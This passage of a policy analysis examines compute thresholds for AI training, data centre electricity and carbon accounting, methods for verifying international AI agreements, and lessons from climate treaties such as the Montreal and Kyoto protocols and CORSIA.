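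Research and development includes much more than the final run that produces a model. Developers try out ideas on smaller models, abandon some runs and train models they never release. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, put the final runs below 25% of spending on research compute, according to Ostrovsky. If Anthropic is similar, and nearly everything it doesn't spend on customers goes to research, its compute divides very roughly as follows:

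| Use | Share of a leading developer's compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | About 30% |
| Final training runs | At most 17% |
| Other research | At least half |

These are shares of spending, but the shares of electricity should be close to them because all three jobs use the same kinds of chips. Another calculation supports the same conclusion: at $2 a chip-hour, a 10^26 FLOP run would have cost Anthropic less than 2% of its half-year bill.

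Other sources give inference a much larger share. Tanner and colleagues cite estimates as high as 80–90% of AI computing, and *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the agency's view that the balance of energy use has shifted "decisively from training to inference". The estimates differ partly because they cover different companies. Anthropic develops models, while many other companies mostly run them, including cloud companies that serve other firms' models and businesses that download free ones. The estimates also differ in what they count as inference. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, a model writes many answers and the software strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Writing those answers is technically inference, but accountants would classify it as research. Inference for users probably takes more than half of AI's electricity worldwide, but the evidence for this is weaker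 than for Anthropic.

On any of these estimates, a compute threshold would save little electricity directly. Fifty runs of 10^26 FLOP would use about 5 TWh on H100s, or 1% of what data centres use in a year, and emit about 2 million tonnes of CO2 at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Banning these runs would reduce electricity use and emissions by less than that, because the owners would use the chips for other work.

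The indirect reduction in emissions could be larger, because companies do most of their other research to prepare for better models. A developer that could never train a model above the threshold might cancel orders for chips. But it might equally look for ways to build better models below the threshold, or sell more of its existing ones. A threshold would reduce emissions substantially only if it came with a limit on chips or discouraged investors enough that companies bought fewer chips.

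### How fast the link between compute and capability loosens

Supporters of a compute limit care about FLOP as an indicator of what a model can do, but that connection weakens every year as training methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which does better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

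Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the rate of improvement. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is the gain from adding compute without changing the methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared small and large models that Meta had trained in the same way, in three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, therefore, developers could reach the same capability with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute.

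The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is. The first two Llama generations imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third result. Scher and colleagues used an earlier estimate of threefold for their draft treaty. The method also assumes that better techniques save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, and there isn't enough data to test this.

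Better chips reduce the electricity further. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year and chips become 40% more efficient, the electricity falls 8.4-fold. For the model in the H100 example, this gives:

| Years later | FLOP needed, falling sixfold a year | Electricity | Electricity if FLOP fall only threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 98 GWh | 98 GWh |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 12 GWh | 23 GWh |
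| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.4 GWh | 5.6 GWh |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.17 GWh | 1.3 GWh |

At the faster rate, training an equally capable model three years later would take about as much electricity as 16 American households use in a year. No plausible rule on carbon or electricity would cover a training run that used so little. A FLOP threshold wouldn't cover it either, unless governments kept lowering the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that monitoring has to cover more and more hardware over time or start with a very large share of it.

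Anthropic has since disclosed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. This casts some doubt on the common finding, which relies heavily on such estimates, that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

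*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, said a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Anthropic had accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. At a sixfold yearly gain, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now will take 10^25 in about 15 months, so the lower threshold will not stay adequate for long either.

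Some supporters of compute limits took the disclosure as very bad news. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure includes the later stages of training, and feared that computers outside any monitoring system might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" models. Nesov guesses that the strongest, such as Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and would still take 10^26 with the newest methods. If so, a threshold of 10^26 could cover the most capable models for now, but only narrowly. The proposed bans at 10^27 would have allowed all of them.

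An agreement could instead limit something closer to capability. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Companies would promise not to go below a given loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Better training methods would not loosen such a limit, because they lower the loss too. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what they know about writing code and solving scientific problems. It also doesn't track electricity consumption, so a climate agreement could not rely on it.

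### Whether efficiency lowers total electricity use

AI's electricity consumption has risen so far, though efficiency gains might eventually reduce it without any agreement. The energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Together, these figures imply that AI did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. The IEA reports that the major model providers tripled their active users over the year, so the work per user grew roughly fivefold.

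People are giving AI harder tasks. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes a move from chat to models that reason at length, and then to agents that turn one request into many calls to a model, with searches and checks in between. Few customers would pay for agents if each call still cost what it did in 2023, so the rise in use is partly a rebound from greater efficiency. But some of it would have happened anyway, because the models improved and more people learned to use them. Efficiency raised total energy consumption only if a tenfold fall in energy per task by itself caused more than a tenfold rise in use. That is possible, but figures for total consumption are not enough to prove it.

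Efficiency gains have also kept data centres' electricity use almost flat in the past. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that the amount of computing in data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Companies were saving electricity by moving work from half-idle servers in their own offices to large, well-run cloud sites, which they could do only once. Demand for computing was also growing more slowly than demand for AI is now. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

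The size of the rebound also depends on the type of efficiency. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the H100 run costs about $8 million, or 6% of the price of renting the chips. A cooling system that saved a tenth of the electricity would hardly change the price of AI, so it would attract few new customers. The savings from a better training method or a faster chip apply to almost the whole cost, so they probably cause a much larger rebound. But where a site's grid connection limits its computing, even savings on cooling lead to more computing. An operator that improved the ratio of total power to computing power from 1.35 to 1.15 could run 17% more chips on the same connection, and most operators would do so while chips and connections are both in short supply.

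A binding cap on electricity would prevent this kind of rebound from raising consumption, but companies would put all efficiency gains into more computing. Climate campaigners could accept that outcome, but the cap would reward companies for the research that people worried about superintelligence most want to stop.

AI may also raise electricity and fuel use outside data centres by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this could add 1–4% to the world's energy demand in 2035, depending on how widely people adopt AI. Well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption by then if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. The added demand could therefore cancel much or all of the saving.

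## Whether compliance could be verified

Members of an agreement might need to check that a data centre exists, its electricity use and carbon emissions, or what its chips compute. For a large site, the checks get harder in that order. Satellites can photograph the building and a meter can record its electricity use, but little about its computing can be observed from outside. Very small sites are an exception, because even finding a cluster of 16 chips is hard.

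### Finding the data centres

AI data centres are easy to recognise from above because they have to get rid of so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. They find most sites through news reports, company announcements and permits, then use satellite images to confirm them. They can estimate how much power the computers can draw by counting the fans on the cooling units. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some errors are larger, as when the researchers misidentified the cooling equipment on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts.

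Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Its researchers concentrate on the largest sites and know most about the United States, where local governments often publish permits, so the remaining compute is not necessarily hidden.

A pause on construction would be the easiest limit to check by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images are better for following construction than for discovering unknown sites. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been only nearing completion in August. Once a building is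 running, ordinary images show little of the activity inside. Thermal cameras may help. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released an image showing the heat from a large bitcoin-mining site in Texas.

Smaller sites are much harder to see. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if its owner is trying to hide it.

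Sales records offer another way to find chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That many H100s in one place could still perform 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day at peak speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory, as export law already requires for some chips, instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

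Electricity meters could reveal much smaller clusters, but only with the host government's help. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use power that steadily. Of 796 larger buildings with published meter data, only six did. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power on its local lines with customers' meter readings and cut electricity theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by more than 80%.

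A cluster that shares a meter with a larger business would not stand out in electricity records, so inspectors would have to visit some buildings. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could contain such a cluster. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years, a developer would need clusters at about 131 of these sites. A random visit would then have a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. Inspectors would need about 5,300 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is about 2,650 visits a year, while the American workplace-safety regulator makes 30,000.

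The number of inspections needed rises steeply as the limit on training compute falls. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would need only two sites, and inspectors would have to make about 90,000 visits a year. Random inspection is therefore a realistic way to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^24.

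Parshall also assumes the inspectors trust the meters, and excludes sites that generate their own power. Those assumptions suit a government policing its own companies. If the United States wanted to check China's small sites, it would have to rely on Chinese meter data or get its own people into Chinese utilities. Without permission, each country can find most of the other's large sites but few of the small ones.

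### Measuring electricity and carbon

A data centre's electricity use is simple to measure if the operator allows it, because good billing meters are accurate to within half a percent. Its carbon emissions are less certain, because they depend on which power stations supply it. For example, two versions of a Harvard team's work give very different emissions for the same 403 American sites over the same twelve months. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) puts them at more than 52 million tons of CO2, while the article the team published in November puts them at 25.7 million tonnes. The estimates of electricity use are much closer, at roughly 90 and 82 TWh. Most of the difference comes from the carbon intensity of the power, which is about 560 grams per kilowatt-hour in the first version and 310 in the second.

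In their reports under the Paris Agreement, governments estimate emissions from fuel by multiplying the coal, oil and gas burned in the country by standard figures for the carbon in each. Experts from other countries review the calculations and can question the officials who made them, but they don't inspect power stations. The totals are fairly reliable because governments tax fuel and companies keep records of buying it. But the totals don't show how much of the fuel was used to power data centres. A data centre that runs its own gas turbines may not even appear under electricity generation, because the reporting rules can place its emissions with those of commercial buildings.

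Most companies calculate their emissions from purchased electricity, known as "scope 2", under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards run by two non-profit organisations. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), a growing number of compulsory disclosure rules also rely on its standards. Companies calculate scope 2 emissions in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the building. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the generators whose output the company has bought through contracts or certificates, regardless of where that electricity went.

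The location-based and market-based methods can give very different results. Microsoft's emissions from electricity in its 2024 financial year were about 10 million tonnes by the location-based method and about 0.26 million by the market-based method. Both figures follow the rules. Company and national reports conflict for the same reason. If the owner of a data centre in Ireland buys certificates from a Norwegian dam, the owner reports lower emissions but Ireland does not.

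Cruz (2026) complains in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* that "100% renewable" has come to mean a yearly total instead of the power that runs the servers. Amazon, for instance, matched all its energy use with clean power while its emissions rose, as Holder (2026) reports in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*. The matching claim sounds better than it is, but it is compatible with rising emissions because Amazon also runs delivery vans and constructs buildings.

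### The dispute over hourly matching

The GHG Protocol has proposed stricter rules under which a certificate would count only if the clean power came from the same grid and in the same hour as the company's consumption (Trellis, *What's next for new rules on power supply emissions*, 2026). Companies would still report location-based figures alongside the market-based ones (GHG Protocol, 2026).

The change would greatly increase the market-based emissions of the 80-megawatt data centre in the earlier example, which bought a year's worth of solar power but used only 42% of it in the hours when the panels produced it. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, its location-based emissions are about 280,000 tonnes a year. Its market-based emissions are zero with yearly matching but would be about 163,000 tonnes with hourly matching.

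Most companies oppose hourly matching. Of 909 respondents to a consultation that closed in January 2026, 70% gave it little or no support, and only 12% of companies favoured it, according to OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026). Apple, Amazon and others want it to be optional, arguing that a compulsory rule would discourage the long-term contracts that pay for new wind and solar farms (*Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol*). The drafters have offered exemptions for smaller organisations, protection for existing contracts and a gradual start (GHG Protocol, *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation Overview Revisions*). The final version should appear in 2027, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *Hourly matching of scope 2 emissions can further incentivise decarbonisation*.

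The companies have a point about incentives, since a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid in another region may avoid more carbon than one next to the data centre. The Protocol is considering a separate method for estimating the emissions a purchase avoids, but those avoided emissions don't justify counting the data centre's night-time electricity as carbon-free.

Negotiators could avoid most of this dispute by using metered electricity and location-based emissions. But an operator that paid for a new wind farm would hardly lower its reported emissions, so a clean-power rule would also need hourly certificates. These seem practical, at least for large companies. Google already uses them and is expanding the system, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026). A common standard such as ITU-T L.1801 would help make the results comparable, but someone would still have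 to check the meter readings.

On-site power plants are harder for a utility to monitor, since their output may never pass through its meters, but inspectors can still see them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, where permits covered 15. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Carbon emissions are also easier to calculate for on-site gas, because metered gas use gives the CO2 almost exactly and the company can't use clean-power certificates to cancel emissions from turbines it owns.

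### Checking what the chips compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of how states might check computing. It is a RAND working paper that draws on interviews with 18 experts. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared jobs match the operator's description and pass any required tests, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one failed, the others could still catch a violation.

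| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for inspectors | Rivals may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared job | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and inspectors re-run samples of declared work | Needs sensors and a computing cluster that both sides trust |
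| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Loyal staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think states could set up the last three with relatively little preparation. They expect that determined states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Some of that work is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, develops a way to monitor the link between a cluster and the outside world, which would avoid putting a device on every chip.

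Power meters are the simplest of the technical tools, and they are better at identifying training than at measuring how much computing a site does. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference lacks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also detected at least 87% of disguised runs within a day, and in small-scale tests the most effective disguise nearly doubled the compute that training needed. They have not yet tried the method on power data from a real data centre, and some other repetitive jobs would set off the alarm.

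To estimate computing from an energy total, inspectors would have to know how much energy each operation takes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. Even with a single number format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. One kilowatt-hour could therefore supply from 1.6 × 10^18 to 3.3 × 10^18 operations.

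According to one calculation, inspectors with a perfectly accurate energy meter who also knew the number format of the declared work could still miss undeclared work equal to between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's total capacity. Energy readings alone are therefore very weak evidence. Several further checks and assumptions reduced this limit to 0.059 times capacity, but they include observing the chip's clock speed from outside, which no inspector can do yet.

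Inspections need no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that they could start immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the other methods to need years of research. One that they consider promising is to limit the speed of connections between small groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while sending a chatbot's text takes very little, so slow connections would hinder training but still allow inference. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, though better methods of training across separate sites would make it less effective.

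They also favour attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, there is little sign that this has happened. Kimpson and colleagues write that relying on a chip's own records would require tamper-resistant hardware and trusted software that do not exist yet.

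A meter can show that chips are off much more reliably than it can show what running chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat a complete shutdown as the fallback wherever monitoring leaves too much doubt. The bluntest limits are the easiest to verify. Inspectors could enforce a cap on chips at declared sites, or a pause on new construction, with today's methods. An agreement that let companies keep running their chips but banned large training runs would depend much more on whistleblowers and spies, probably for several years.

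### Whether a climate register could serve arms control

If a climate agreement set up the register of large data centres described earlier, inspectors for a compute agreement could use it too. A large building that appeared in satellite images but not in the register would need explaining, and utilities looking for hidden clusters could rule out the registered sites.

The electricity figure would also put a rough upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. A 10-megawatt site running at full power all year uses about 88 GWh. On the earlier assumptions, that is enough for about 9 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s, or 1.6 × 10^26 on GB200s. Inspectors could conclude that the site alone had not trained a model with 10^27 FLOP that year. But a one-gigawatt site could do a hundred times as much computing, so inspectors could rule out almost nothing from its entry in the register.

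A yearly total of electricity use doesn't distinguish training from inference. The training detector needs at least two readings a second, or 63 million a year, while even an hourly clean-power rule needs only 8,760 readings a year. The same meter could serve both purposes if it took fast readings for arms inspectors and released only hourly or yearly totals to the climate body. Because the fast readings reveal much more about what a company is doing, governments would have to agree to them separately.

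Some governments might refuse to join the register because yearly electricity use is enough to estimate how many chips a site has, and the United States and China both treat their best computing as a military asset. The Trump administration already describes climate concerns as an excuse for centralised control, so it would probably see a climate register that also tracked computing power as confirmation of that view. The EU's reporting law exempts data centres that serve only defence and civil protection. That exemption would be workable in a climate agreement but not in one on computing power, because military sites are the ones a rival would most want to inspect.

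Governments that refused to report to the register would keep less secret than they might hope, because Epoch AI already publishes power estimates for many of the largest sites and intelligence agencies presumably know more. The register would mainly add actual electricity use and sites too small for satellites to find reliably. A government worried about secrecy might therefore accept yearly figures for sites above 10 megawatts but resist anything more frequent or detailed.

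Climate campaigners have more to lose than safety advocates from combining the two purposes. The campaigners mostly need yearly totals, which they could get without mentioning arms control. Safety advocates would benefit from the published figures anyway, but would still have to negotiate for inspections.

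## What climate and environmental treaties show about participation and compliance

Even good inspection cannot make an agreement work if the main countries refuse to join. Governments have spent decades trying to persuade each other to join environmental treaties, with results ranging from the near-complete success of the ozone treaty to a shipping deal that stalled for a second time on 4 December 2026.

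### Why a country would join

The economist Scott Barrett argued in a 1994 article, and later in the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), that environmental treaties must be self-enforcing because nobody can force a country to join or stay. A treaty therefore lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving, and grows only if outsiders would do better by joining.

A simplified version of Barrett's model shows how demanding this is. Suppose each of 20 identical countries can cut emissions at a cost of 100, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 30. If everyone cuts, each country gains 500 (20 × 30 − 100). But a country that cuts alone loses 70, and a country that stays out still gets 30 from each country that cuts, at no cost to itself.

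In this model, only four countries form a lasting treaty, and each gains 20. If one left, the other three would each lose 10 by carrying on, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. A fifth country stays out because it gains 120 by doing so and only 50 by joining.

Members can change this by restricting trade with outsiders. The table assumes that the restrictions cost an outsider 10 for each country already in the treaty.

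| Countries already in | Gain from staying out | Gain from staying out, with trade restrictions | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 80 | 50 |
| 7 | 210 | 140 | 140 |
| 8 | 240 | 160 | 170 |
| 19 | 570 | 380 | 500 |

Once eight countries are in, every other country does better by joining, so all 20 end up as members. With fewer than seven, the trade restrictions are too weak and membership falls. Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat to restrict trade, even though doing so usually hurts them too.

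Paying countries to join can also work. If the fifth country joined, it would lose 70, but the first four would gain another 120 between them, which is more than enough to compensate it.

### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely and added other chemicals to the protocol, and every member of the UN eventually joined. The protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

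The circumstances of the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. Barrett cites estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and benefit it by about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost.

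Cutting its own CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even without a treaty, but it needed one to stop other countries from making the CFCs that it gave up. China and India were the main worry, because hundreds of millions of people there were about to buy their first refrigerator.

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions and funding to encourage countries to join. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993, and they also restricted imports of products containing CFCs. Developing countries got an extra ten years to make their cuts. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs of complying, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, roughly the cost of one 100-megawatt AI data centre.

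Evidence from other treaties suggests that the money mattered. Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker (2013) studied more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that promises of assistance substantially increased participation. Precise obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not, so governments seem to object more to specific commitments than to having them checked.

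Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been good but not automatic. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and by the end of 2000 donors had paid to close its last plants making them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on producers, and emissions had fallen again by 2019.

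The protocol is also the best evidence that the United States will accept binding climate rules when they suit its companies. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment, which adds limits on HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. American manufacturers already had replacements for HFCs to sell and would have lost export markets if the United States had stayed out.

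### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries, but not developing ones, binding emissions targets for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. Five months before the final talks, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. President Clinton signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

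The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once it was ratified by countries that had produced at least 55% of rich countries' CO2 emissions in 1990. Without the United States, it could not meet that threshold unless Russia ratified, and Russia used this leverage well. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but they had fallen by about a third since the Soviet economy collapsed, so it had spare allowances to sell. It ratified in 2004, six months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

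Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 with an emissions target of 6% below 1990 levels, but its emissions were far above 1990 levels by the time the target applied. The government said that meeting the target would require buying C$14 billion of emissions credits from abroad. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended.

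Leaving was easy because the penalty was weak. A country that missed its target by 100 million tonnes would lose 130 million tonnes of allowances in the next period, but it could offset this loss by negotiating a looser target for that period, or avoid it by refusing to take one. Japan and Russia complied with their first targets and then declined to take second ones.

All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues, though nine emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference with credits. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance with a treaty often means governments promised little more than they would have done anyway. Much of the compliance with Kyoto resulted from the Soviet collapse and the 2008 financial crisis, which reduced emissions.

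Estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's effect on emissions differ. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated that it cut emissions within countries with targets by about 7%. But those countries imported more carbon-intensive goods, so the emissions from their consumption did not fall. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared each major emitter with a weighted mix of countries without targets and found little evidence of any reduction. The protocol's effect was probably small, and increased emissions elsewhere offset at least part of it.

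### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement solved Kyoto's participation problem by letting each country choose its own target. Nearly every country joined because joining committed governments to almost nothing beyond what they had already decided to do, though the United States has still left twice.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the resulting plans with the agreement's goals every year. In its October 2026 report, UNEP found that countries can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). In the best scenario still available, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and comes back down by 2100. That would take a 45% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035. Governments' current plans, if carried out in full, would cut emissions by 11–15%, between a quarter and a third of what is needed.

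The plans lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) independently estimates the same warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets and finds that overall progress has stalled for five years.

These numbers don't prove that the agreement has failed. When governments adopted it in 2015, most projections of warming under existing policies were between 3 and 4°C. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain much of the improvement since, and nobody can say with much confidence how much of the rest is due to Paris. Losing a member also does less damage than it would to a treaty with a fixed total. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), UNEP expected the American withdrawal to add about 0.1°C of warming.

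Governments would probably repeat this pattern with data centres. Most would be willing to include them in their national climate plans, but few would choose a target that slowed construction.

### The aviation offset scheme

Aviation and shipping resemble data centres more closely than whole economies do. Each is a single industry with mobile assets, mostly private owners and a UN agency that sets technical rules.

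The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) runs the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which exists largely because the EU tried to act alone. The EU intended to charge airlines from 2012 for the CO2 from every flight to or from its airports. China and the United States objected, and Chinese airlines held up orders for European Airbus planes. In 2013 the EU limited the charge to flights within Europe while it waited for a global scheme, and ICAO's members agreed on CORSIA in 2016.

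CORSIA requires airlines to buy credits from projects that claim to reduce emissions elsewhere, but it doesn't limit the airlines' own emissions. Airlines need credits only for the industry's growth above a baseline of 85% of 2019 emissions. If emissions on the covered routes return to their 2019 level, the excess is 15% of the total, so an airline that emits a million tonnes must buy 150,000 credits. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) gives a credit price of $10–22. At $20, the airline pays $3 million. If it had to buy EU allowances at €80 for all its emissions, it would pay €80 million.

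The scheme covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part, and then it covers every airline on that route, so no airline gains an advantage from being based in a country outside the scheme. Participation grew from 88 states in 2021 to 134 for 2027, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026). After 16 countries offered training and other help to 125 others, states reported 99% of 2024 emissions, a better reporting record than the EU has achieved for data centres.

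CORSIA's effect on emissions is much less impressive. Brazzola estimates that it covers only about 60% of international aviation emissions, because China, India, Russia and Brazil have stayed out of the voluntary phase. From 2027 the scheme becomes compulsory for countries with a large share of air traffic, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, expects coverage of about 85% (*Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework*). But the campaign group Transport & Environment says in *Flying blind* that neither China nor the United States has put the scheme into national law, and that most available credits do not represent real reductions.

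IATA expects the scheme to have mitigated about 200 million tonnes of CO2 by the end of 2026. Brazzola found only about 32 million tonnes of eligible credits available in July, so IATA's figure presumably includes credits that airlines have yet to buy.

In July 2026 the European Commission concluded that CORSIA had not met its criteria for ambition and coverage, as GreenAir News reported. It proposed charging for departing flights within 5,000 kilometres from 2029, which would exclude flights to the United States and China. ICAO objected that airlines could pay twice for the same emissions.

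A similar scheme for data centres would be cheap enough to attract many members. If operators had to offset emissions above 85% of the 2025 level and total emissions doubled by 2035, they would need credits for a little under 60% of what they emitted. At $20 a credit, the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example would pay about $3 million a year, which is less than half a percent of its annual costs and too little to make any developer choose a different power source. The EU's role is more encouraging for supporters of data-centre rules. It has a large market, and its threat to act alone got other countries to agree to a scheme.

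### The shipping framework

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, roughly ten times as much as data centres. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping regulator, approved a Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework would have set the first binding worldwide carbon price on any industry.

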